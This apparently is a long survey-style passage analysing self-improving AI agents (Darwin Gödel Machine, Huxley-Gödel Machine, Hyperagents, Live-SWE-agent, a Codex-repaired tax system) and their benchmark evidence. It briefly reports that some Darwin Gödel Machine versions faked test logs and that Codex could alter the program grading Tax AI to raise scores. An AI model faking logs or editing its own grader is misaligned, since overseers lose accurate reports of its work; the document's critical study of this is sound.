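|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 69% |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 6% |

Agent A has the best score, but the search has already tried four working variations of it, so B is now more likely than A to be chosen as the next parent. Before A had any working variations, its chance of being chosen was 63%. C is unlikely to be chosen, but its chance never falls to zero, so the search can still return to it if the other lines stop improving.

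### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked by April 2025, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark score is more reliable, because picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours agents that scored well by chance.

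Many of the edits improved the agent's tools, letting it view a range of lines and replace a particular piece of text without overwriting the whole file. Others changed its workflow, so that it made several attempts at a task, took account of earlier attempts in later ones, and had a model choose the best result. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also lists a step that validates the agent's changes to the code and a history of what it had tried and why it failed. The agent made these improvements itself, though an experienced developer would probably have thought of most of them. The same account reports that some versions faked test logs, a form of reward hacking.

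Making several attempts and choosing among them is a form of retrying, so part of the rise on SWE-bench may come from using more computation on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones. They don't compare the first and last agents at equal cost. The search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

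The DGM's scores are also from 2025, and better models have since overtaken them. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November of that year, mini-SWE-agent solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. Mini-SWE-agent is a human-written scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. The DGM is therefore better evidence that an agent can improve its own program than that self-modification is the quickest way to get a good coding agent.

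### How much self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran the method with different parts removed to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table are from the search tasks, not the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
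| Always edits the best agent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the agents barely improved, because one bad edit handicapped every later version. With the full archive, the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their own parents. A search that always built on the top scorer would have discarded them.

The version with a fixed editor is more informative about self-modification. In this version, the starting agent made every edit with its crude tools and still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a capable model propose edits and then testing those edits. Letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11 points and raised the share of children that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. Both results are what one would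 expect if better editing tools help an agent edit itself.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 11-point gap. The full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap on Polyglot is large compared with that variation, but the run-to-run variation on SWE-bench is unknown.

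### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

o1 read the logs and hidden tests of the same tasks later used to score the agents, so the DGM could in principle have written answers into its own code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of this. Tests on different tasks provide stronger evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and did nearly as well as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

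The edits also helped other models on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the improved one, while o3-mini solved 23.0% and 33.0%. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, so that scaffold's clumsy tools probably limited the newer model.

On Polyglot, changing the model removed nearly all the benefit. The scaffold developed with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain is about three more exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues treat the results as further evidence that the improvements generalise.

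### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption on completed searches. For each agent, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score any of its descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM and 0.444 for SICA, so an agent's score only partly predicted how well its descendants would do.

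Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its whole family. If $D(a)$ is the set containing agent $a$ and all its descendants when the search ends, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in D(a)} U(a')\right]$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, a clade being an ancestor together with all its descendants. It is the score one can expect from the best agent that the line will produce. The search can't know this in advance, so the HGM estimates it by pooling the tests that the family has taken so far:

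$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests, but its two children pass only 3 and 2 of 10. The family has passed 11 of 30, or 37%. A second agent passes 4 of 10, and its children pass 6 and 7, so that family has passed 17 of 30, or 57%. The first agent has the higher score, but the second seems better to modify. The family's pass rate is an average, while the quantity it estimates depends on the best descendant, so the HGM gives more of its tests to agents that are doing well, which pulls the average towards them.

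To choose which agent to modify, the HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its family's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide if the family has taken few tests and narrow if it has taken many, so the HGM sometimes picks from a new family even when its estimate is lower. The distributions also narrow as the budget runs out, so late in the search the HGM more often picks agents from the families with the highest estimates.

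The DGM runs a full set of tests on every working child as soon as it exists, whereas the HGM decides after each single test whether to run another or create a new agent. It creates one whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. If a child fails its first nine tests, the HGM can test other agents before returning to it.

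#### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew the exact CMP of every agent could reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions about which rewrites to accept. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, and that an agent's chance of passing a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before. It also assumes that each rewrite uses exactly one unit of the budget and that nothing else, including the Gödel machine's search for proofs, uses any.

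Real searches violate at least the last assumption. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost the DGM about $350, so testing its 41 working children probably came to around $14,000 of the $22,000. More importantly, the theorem applies to the exact CMP, and the HGM has only an estimate. The theorem gives a reason to target CMP, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the agents that the HGM finds.

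The case for the estimate is therefore empirical. Its correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues excluded the tests that would have revealed the answer. Both correlations are weighted towards agents with more tests. With equal weights, the estimate's lead over SICA on SWE-bench was much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.444.

#### Results against the DGM and SICA

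Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks.

| Method | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | CPU-hours (SWE-bench) | CPU-hours (Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
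| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which is too few to show that it finds better agents. Its time savings are more convincing, though some of them come from running tests and edits in parallel. SICA kept exceeding the model's context window after 360 tests.

In a larger experiment on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM improved an agent with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same model. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design, which seems fair for this benchmark and this model, although the search took 8,000 tests.

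### Making tools during a task

Live-SWE-agent is a much cheaper alternative. It adds instructions to mini-SWE-agent saying that the model may write its own tools, as scripts, whenever they would help. After every step, a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new or revised tool would be useful. Xia and colleagues found that the model needed this reminder to write tools that suited the problem.

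Some of the tools are general. In one case, the model wrote an editing script that prints a warning if the text it should replace isn't in the file. The standard command, `sed`, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent can wrongly believe it has fixed a bug. Other tools are useful for a single problem, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form. A model could hardly have known it would need this script before it looked at the problem.

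| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified are modest, but they appear with all four models and require no search beforehand. Xia and colleagues call the method self-evolution of the scaffold, but the loop stays the same. The agent also starts each problem with only the command line, so it adapts to each task but doesn't learn from one task to the next.

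Xia and colleagues report that Live-SWE-agent, a rival to structural learning, solved 65.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% for the HGM. They took the HGM's score from its own paper, and the two agents began with different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show that making tools works better than rewriting the program. It does suggest that the starting scaffold matters a great deal. Plain mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of code, solved 59.8% of the full benchmark with GPT-5 mini, only 1.6 points less than the HGM's agent after 8,000 tests. A developer could have had most of the HGM's improvement by starting with mini-SWE-agent.

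### When the scaffold or the model is already strong

Results like these have led to the view that scaffold improvement saturates, with little left to gain once the starting agent is good. The HGM fits this pattern, gaining 16.7 points from a start of 40.0% but only 8.2 from 53.2%, with ten times as many tests. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, strong 2026 models gained nothing on new tasks from revisions to their scaffolds.

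*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the HGM's search but gives the model more evidence when it edits. The DGM and the HGM base each edit on one failed attempt, which may have failed for reasons specific to that task. The MGM can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, to find a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task, to find what one should copy from the other. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the MGM's Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% after 24 edits and 200 tests.

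One problem with comparing gains in points is that an agent that starts at 70% cannot gain 40. The share of failures that the search removed is a fairer measure:

| Search | Start | Best agent | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| HGM, 60 SWE-bench tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% | 28% |
| HGM, all 500 SWE-bench tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% |
| MGM, 60 SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
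| MGM, Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 93.2% | 86% |

By this measure, the size of the improvement seems to depend on how many of the failures the scaffold caused, and a high starting score doesn't by itself predict a small improvement. Qwen3.6 could evidently solve nearly all the Polyglot exercises, but the starting scaffold hindered it.

The 93.2% comes from a single successful search, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few independent runs. The search reached only 79.7% without one of the two new kinds of comparison and 74.6% without the other, about the same as the HGM's 77.9% with this model. Another run of the full method might therefore do worse. But the agent it found is clearly good. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, its scaffold solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. It also raised Qwen's score on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from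 16.7% to 26.7%, while the HGM's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples of scaffold faults that a model can find just by reading the code. The scaffold may not show the model whether a command succeeded, may hang while waiting for output, or may parse only part of a reply. In one run on mini-SWE-agent, ten rounds of editing produced six accepted versions. A scaffold has a limited number of such faults, and the paper leaves open how progress would change once the obvious ones are gone.

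The underlying model also limits how much an agent can gain by rewriting its scaffold. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite its own scaffold for a series of text-based games. Its progress scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four games of moderate difficulty but didn't improve on NetHack, the hardest. Zhou attributes the NetHack result to the model lacking abilities that a better scaffold can't supply, and to the agent making progress so rarely that the scores don't show which edits help. Zhou also turned off the model's reasoning during play to isolate the scaffold's effect, so the gains might be smaller for a model that is allowed to reason.

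Other evidence points to a limit that scaffold changes can't remove. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that 30 agents from one model family tended to fail on the same tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, a majority of the agents failed. The paper argues that returns diminish while the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. New tools or tests might enlarge that set and start another period of improvement, but a frozen model still eventually imposes a ceiling. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper proposes an experiment to test it but doesn't run it.

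### A tax system that Codex repairs

Benchmarks come with tests, but a business has to work out what counts as a failure. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings approached this for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Their system, Tax AI, reads clients' documents and drafts US tax returns. It processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 season, and Codex wrote many of the fixes to its program.

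Suppose Tax AI keeps leaving out the number of days for which a client rented out a property. The repair goes roughly like this:

1. Accountants fill in the missing number as they review each draft, and the system records what it proposed, what they changed and what they finally filed.
2. The system groups similar corrections. Some reflect an accountant's preference or a figure from last year's return, so people help to sort these from real errors.
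3. A reviewed group becomes a task for Codex, with source documents, expected answers and a set of tests.
4. Codex looks for the cause, edits the code that extracts the figure or enters it on the form, and reruns the tests for this error along with broader ones.
5. Codex submits the change for engineers to review. Ambiguous cases go back to the product team.

People still do much of the work. Engineers decide on the architecture and the product and release each change. Accountants correct the drafts and approve every final filing. Codex can edit only a limited part of the program, which extracts figures and maps them to tax forms, and it can read the production records but not alter them. Reaching 90% precision and recall on rental properties alone took about six weeks and what Srinivasan and colleagues call "substantial engineering oversight".

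When Tax AI launched, 25% of its returns had at least 75% of their fields correct. Six weeks later, 86% did. A return with a quarter of its fields wrong still counts as a success by this measure, so these figures are not overall accuracy rates. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from Codex, because engineers worked on the system throughout and there was no comparison with a version they maintained without it.

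Tax AI is also less of a self-modifying agent than the title suggests. Codex is a separate meta agent, as in ADAS, and improving Tax AI doesn't make Codex better at repairing it. The arrangement still shares a weakness with self-modifying systems, because Codex may adjust the program that grades Tax AI's answers if that program counts harmless differences as errors. Such a change can raise the measured score without making tax returns more accurate, so the engineers who review Codex's work have to check its edits to the grader at least as carefully as its edits to the product.

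## Agents that rewrite their own method of improvement

Codex does not get better at making repairs by repairing Tax AI. An agent that edits itself might get better at editing, because each version creates the next. If later versions are better at editing, each round should produce a larger improvement than the last or require fewer resources.

An agent can get steadily better at its tasks while its ability to improve itself stays the same. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated optimization is not by itself recursive improvement. Improvement is recursive only if the gains from one round make the agent better at producing the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a change the agent keeps alters how it produces later improvements. An agent that garbled its own editing instructions would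 pass this looser test, so this section uses the stricter one.

In programming, an agent's skill at its tasks is hard to distinguish from its skill at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its agents on repairing Python projects, and each agent is itself a Python project. Even so, an agent's score only partly predicted how well its descendants would do. In other domains, such as arithmetic puzzles, the two skills may be unrelated.

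Developers usually design the improvement procedure themselves. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed procedure eventually stops working because the agent moves to a new kind of task or becomes too capable for it. For example, a loop that trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers is of little use for teaching fine motor skills. A loop in which the agent checks its own work helps less once the agent can solve problems that it can't reliably check. They conclude that agents should make more of the decisions about what and how to learn.

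STOP, from 2024, was an early attempt. As *Dalek* (2026) describes it, STOP starts with an improver, a program that uses a language model to raise another program's score. It then gives the improver its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so a program that rewrites its own method of improvement can also make that method worse.

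### A task agent and a meta agent in one program

In *Hyperagents*, Jenny Zhang and colleagues extend the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than programming. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work, and a meta agent that can edit both the task agent's code and its own.

Both agents start out very simple. The task agent makes one call to the model and returns the reply. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also see where earlier test results are stored and how many iterations remain.

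The search works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with the same kind of archive and a similar rule for choosing parents. But instead of following a fixed diagnosis, the parent's meta agent decides for itself what to change in a copy of the whole program, and it can also change how it decides. It can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls, but not the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents.

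A smaller experiment did let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote a version of a classic method that gives a bonus to options the search has tried less often. The average test score over two kinds of task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, and there is no sign that the agents found a better rule than the researchers did.

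### Paper review and robot rewards

The main experiment used two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robot task, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot, and the robot learns to move by maximising that score. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they instead had to write a reward for getting the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

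The researchers ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The table gives the median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
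| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for not using the answer format the scoring program expected, not because the model couldn't judge papers. An agent that gets the format right can score about 0.5 without any judgement. One version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. A better comparison is the 0.630 scored by a reviewing agent that people designed for an earlier project, AI-Scientist-v2. The median hyperagent judged eight more papers out of 100 correctly than that agent did, although the confidence interval includes 0.630.

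Part of the gain on robot rewards also came from learning the interface. The starting agent often wrote functions that used variables the simulator didn't have. In one run, the eighth generation added a list of the valid variables to the task agent's instructions, which ended those failures. The later agents also learned something about designing rewards. The obvious reward for height, height itself, scores 0.348 and produces a robot that stands as tall as it can. Jumping gets the body higher, but to learn it the robot has to crouch first. Full Hyperagents nearly always produced rewards that made the robot jump.

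The version with a fixed meta agent is the important comparison, because it shows what the search can do if the method of improvement never changes. It did significantly worse on both tasks. (The evidence is thinner than "significantly" suggests. An exact two-sided version of the test the researchers used can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs, so their result of less than 0.05 presumably comes from a one-sided test or an approximation.)

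The fixed meta agent was also a weak baseline because it had only its one-sentence instruction. When people wrote better instructions for these tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the full Hyperagents system did not do significantly better. Making the meta agent editable seems to remove the need for engineers to write those instructions, but it did not clearly improve on the results they achieved.

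An editable meta agent brought no visible advantage on Polyglot, where solving tasks and editing the agent require largely the same skills. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had earlier improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

### The notes that the meta agent kept

The meta agent also edited itself. Without being told to keep records, it wrote a program that logged the score of every generation and calculated whether recent scores were better than older ones. It wrote other code to warn when a reviewing agent gave nearly every paper the same verdict. After one such warning, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Another edit made it plan according to its remaining budget and make large changes while it had more than five iterations left, but only safe ones near the end.

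The agent also gave itself a written memory. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 had the best accuracy, 63%, but was too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced at 61%, and it recommended combining the two. In a later entry, it noted that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time, because the previous edit had overcorrected. It blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection.

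In this case, structural learning led to verbal learning. The agent changed its control program so that it could write lessons and read them before its next edit. The lessons are much like those Reflexion writes after a failed task, but they are about how to improve an agent. They carry the same risk, since the agent may be wrong about why an edit failed.

The researchers credit these records for much of what the meta agent learned. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun the search without the memory or the performance log to test it.

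### Testing the meta agent on a new task

Testing whether an agent has become a better improver requires giving its earlier and later versions the same starting agent to improve and the same budget. Comparing its early gains with its later ones isn't enough, because the program being improved changes along with the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example with two agents that both score zero. Any improver would raise one of them by 0.1 and the other by 0.8, perhaps because the second has a single bug that is easy to fix. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver on the second, the later one looks far better even if the two improvers are equally good.

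*Hyperagents* makes this kind of comparison with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent $M$ gets a starting task agent $A_0$ and may produce up to $k$ new ones. The researchers pick the new agent with the best score on validation tasks, $A_k^*$, and compare it with the starting agent on separate test tasks:

$$\text{imp@}k = U(A_k^*) - U(A_0)$$

Here $U$ is the test score. $M$ stays fixed throughout, because otherwise the result would mix its initial ability with what it learned along the way.

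For the new task, they chose grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, then gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, none of which had involved mathematics. To find agents that were good at producing better agents, they used a growth score:

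$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{\,\text{dist}(i,j)}$$

$D(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score, and $\text{dist}(i,j)$ is the number of generations between agents $i$ and $j$. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.70. The agent's growth score is $(0.06 - 0.03 + 0.072)/3 = 0.034$. The grandchild's gain is twice the better child's but adds only slightly more to the growth score, because it came a generation later.

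They then transferred either the whole hyperagent or only one of its parts, and replaced any part they left out with its original simple version. Each of the five runs lasted 50 iterations.

| Part transferred | Median imp@50 | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

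This is good evidence that the meta agents had become better improvers. The worst result with a transferred meta agent was 0.54, and the best with neither agent transferred was 0.13. Chen and colleagues had objected in October that the transfer experiment moved the task agent and the meta agent together, so nobody could tell which one helped. That objection does not apply to the November version of the paper, because its "neither" and "meta agent only" rows start from the same task agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task, so what they had learned did not carry over.

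It is less clear how much the meta agents had improved. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format. In four of the five runs without transfer, the original meta agent made 50 attempts and never got the score above 0.01, so it probably never fixed the format. A meta agent that routinely reads test results would notice the problem almost at once. Once the format was fixed, giving every solution the same grade might score about 0.35, judging by the mix of grades that one agent recorded in its own instructions. Much of the 0.620 could therefore come from the habit of reading test results. A harder test would start with a task agent that already gives valid answers, and compare the transferred meta agent with one instructed to read the results.

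The budgets were also not quite equal. Each meta agent had 50 iterations, but one that has rewritten itself may call the model more often per iteration.

### Whether the gains compound

If better improvers produce still better improvers, a head start should grow over time. To test this, the researchers let the transferred hyperagents keep improving at mathematics grading for 200 iterations, now with the meta agent free to change. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720), while hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference is not statistically significant.

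The gap after 50 iterations with fixed meta agents had been about 0.63. The two experiments differ in more than length, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the transferred agents seem to have improved faster at first and the others to have caught up later. A compounding advantage would have widened the gap. The researchers point out, fairly, that gains become harder near the top of the scale. That could hide a real difference between the improvers, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

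They also tried starting from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, together with a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the best agent scored 0.700 on the test set, compared with 0.670 for the original. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new grader correctly gave intermediate marks more often. It was slightly worse at recognising fully correct solutions. This shows that the method can improve a fairly good agent, but not that the improvement speeds up.

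*Hyperagents* describes its gains as compounding across runs in its conclusion, but acknowledges in its introduction that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The evidence fits the introduction better, because progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The researchers think the fixed set of tasks may be the cause.

### Other tests of improvers

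AIDE², a system from Weco AI, rewrites agents that do machine-learning research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites of a simple research agent and kept seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

Chen and colleagues calculate that if 99 proposals were all useless and their scores varied only by chance, a system that kept every proposal that set a new record score would still keep about four. The seven rewrites kept are therefore only limited evidence of improvement. Stronger evidence is that the final agent matched or beat Weco's product on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites.

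That run improved the agent repeatedly but not, strictly speaking, recursively, because Weco's product did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had two editors try to improve it further, Weco's product and the agent itself, with three 50-step runs each. The average final scores were 0.782 for the product and 0.780 for the agent. The agent got near its final score in about 20 steps and the product in about 40, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion from, and more would have cost too much.

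The test also sets a higher bar than recursive improvement requires, because it compares the agent as an editor with a strong product. Recursive improvement only requires the agent to have become a better editor than it used to be, and checking that would have meant trying the original simple agent as an editor too.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with equal budgets. One of the four, MetaRSI, made two copies of the same system and used the original improver on one and the updated improver on the other. The original raised its copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised its copy's score by 7.2.

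The survey by Wu and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey came out in September, before the version of *Hyperagents* that tested the meta agent separately. That test adds to the evidence that systems can get better at producing improvements in limited settings, but provides no evidence that self-improvement accelerates.

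### What acceleration would look like

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) asks researchers to show that a revised improver can be kept, reused and made to produce greater improvements under comparable conditions. One such comparison can show that an improver got better. Showing acceleration takes a series of them. Let $g(S, I_t)$ be the gain that version $t$ of the improver achieves from a starting agent $S$ on a fixed budget. The advantage of each version over the one before is

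$$d_t = g(S, I_t) - g(S, I_{t-1})$$

The improver is getting better as long as $d_t$ is positive, and its progress is accelerating only if $d_t$ also grows. The gains in this table are invented:

| Version of the improver | Levelling off | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 6.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 7.0 points | 6.0 points | 7.0 points |
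| 3 | 7.5 points | 7.0 points | 10.0 points |

All three columns show recursive improvement. After version 1, the system that is levelling off looks the most promising, so two versions are not enough to tell the three systems apart. The starting agent also needs plenty of room to improve, or the scores will flatten however good the improver gets. The time taken to produce each version matters too, because an improver that gains twice as much but takes ten times as long to develop does not speed up progress.

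STOP came close to this design by testing the improver from each round on the same tasks and starting programs. The paper on another system in the audit by Chen and colleagues reports that the process helped when the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 were tested on one task agent, but it doesn't state that the meta agents had equal budgets.

The data for a better test may already exist. *Hyperagents* released its agents and logs, so someone could give the meta agents from iterations 25, 50, 75 and 100 of each run the same new task. Based on the paper's estimates, testing all five runs would take roughly 440 million tokens.

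## Structural learning in the model itself: weights, training and architecture

In every experiment so far in which an agent rewrote its program, the model underneath stayed frozen, and that put a ceiling on what the rewriting could achieve. Raising the ceiling means changing the model. The agent's own part in such a change comes in three degrees:

1. A developer trains the model on its agent's experience. The agent supplies the trajectories and people decide the rest.
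2. The model writes its own training data, or its own instructions for changing the weights, within a procedure that people designed and that stays fixed.
3. The model designs a new training method or architecture, for itself or for a successor.

All three are structural learning, but only the second and third are structural self-modification.

Ren and colleagues trace the idea of a model changing its own weights to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network that sets the weights of another network, and then one that learns to modify its own. Those networks worked on raw numbers, whereas a language model can also write text to train on or a program that edits its weights.

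### How reflections become weight updates

An agent's experience is mostly text, which has to be converted into numbers for training. Tayal and colleagues order the conversion methods by how much of the text they keep. At one extreme, each training example contains a task, a full critique of a first answer, and the corrected answer. At the other, the critique is reduced to a single judgement that one answer was better than another. The usual score at the end of a trajectory carries just as little information. For example, an agent that finds the right shoes but orders them in the wrong colour scores zero, the same as an agent that never opened the shop.

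Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, recover some of the lost information by having the model reflect on each attempt. One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, and the agent attempts it several times. In half of the attempts the context includes lessons from earlier rounds, and in the other half it doesn't.
2. After each attempt, the model reads the trajectory. It estimates what share of the task the agent completed, predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and writes a lesson.
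3. The program converts the estimate into a bonus and adds it to the ordinary reward.
4. It stores the lesson. It also updates a usefulness score for each lesson the agent had read, depending on how those attempts turned out.
5. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares the attempts by total reward and adjusts the weights.

The bonus is

$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the estimated share of the task completed and $\Phi$ is the highest average success rate the agent has reached on that task so far. Say the model gives the wrong-coloured shoes a $\phi$ of 0.6. If the agent has never managed more than 25% on this task, the bonus is 0.35. Once it has averaged 70%, the same near miss earns nothing.

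The bonus helps most when every attempt fails. If eight attempts fail with the same score, each score equals the group's average, so the weights don't change. The bonus raises the near miss's score above the average, and training then makes its actions more probable.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four environments, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make the board unsolvable.

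| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with Reflexion | 42.7% | 28.8% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
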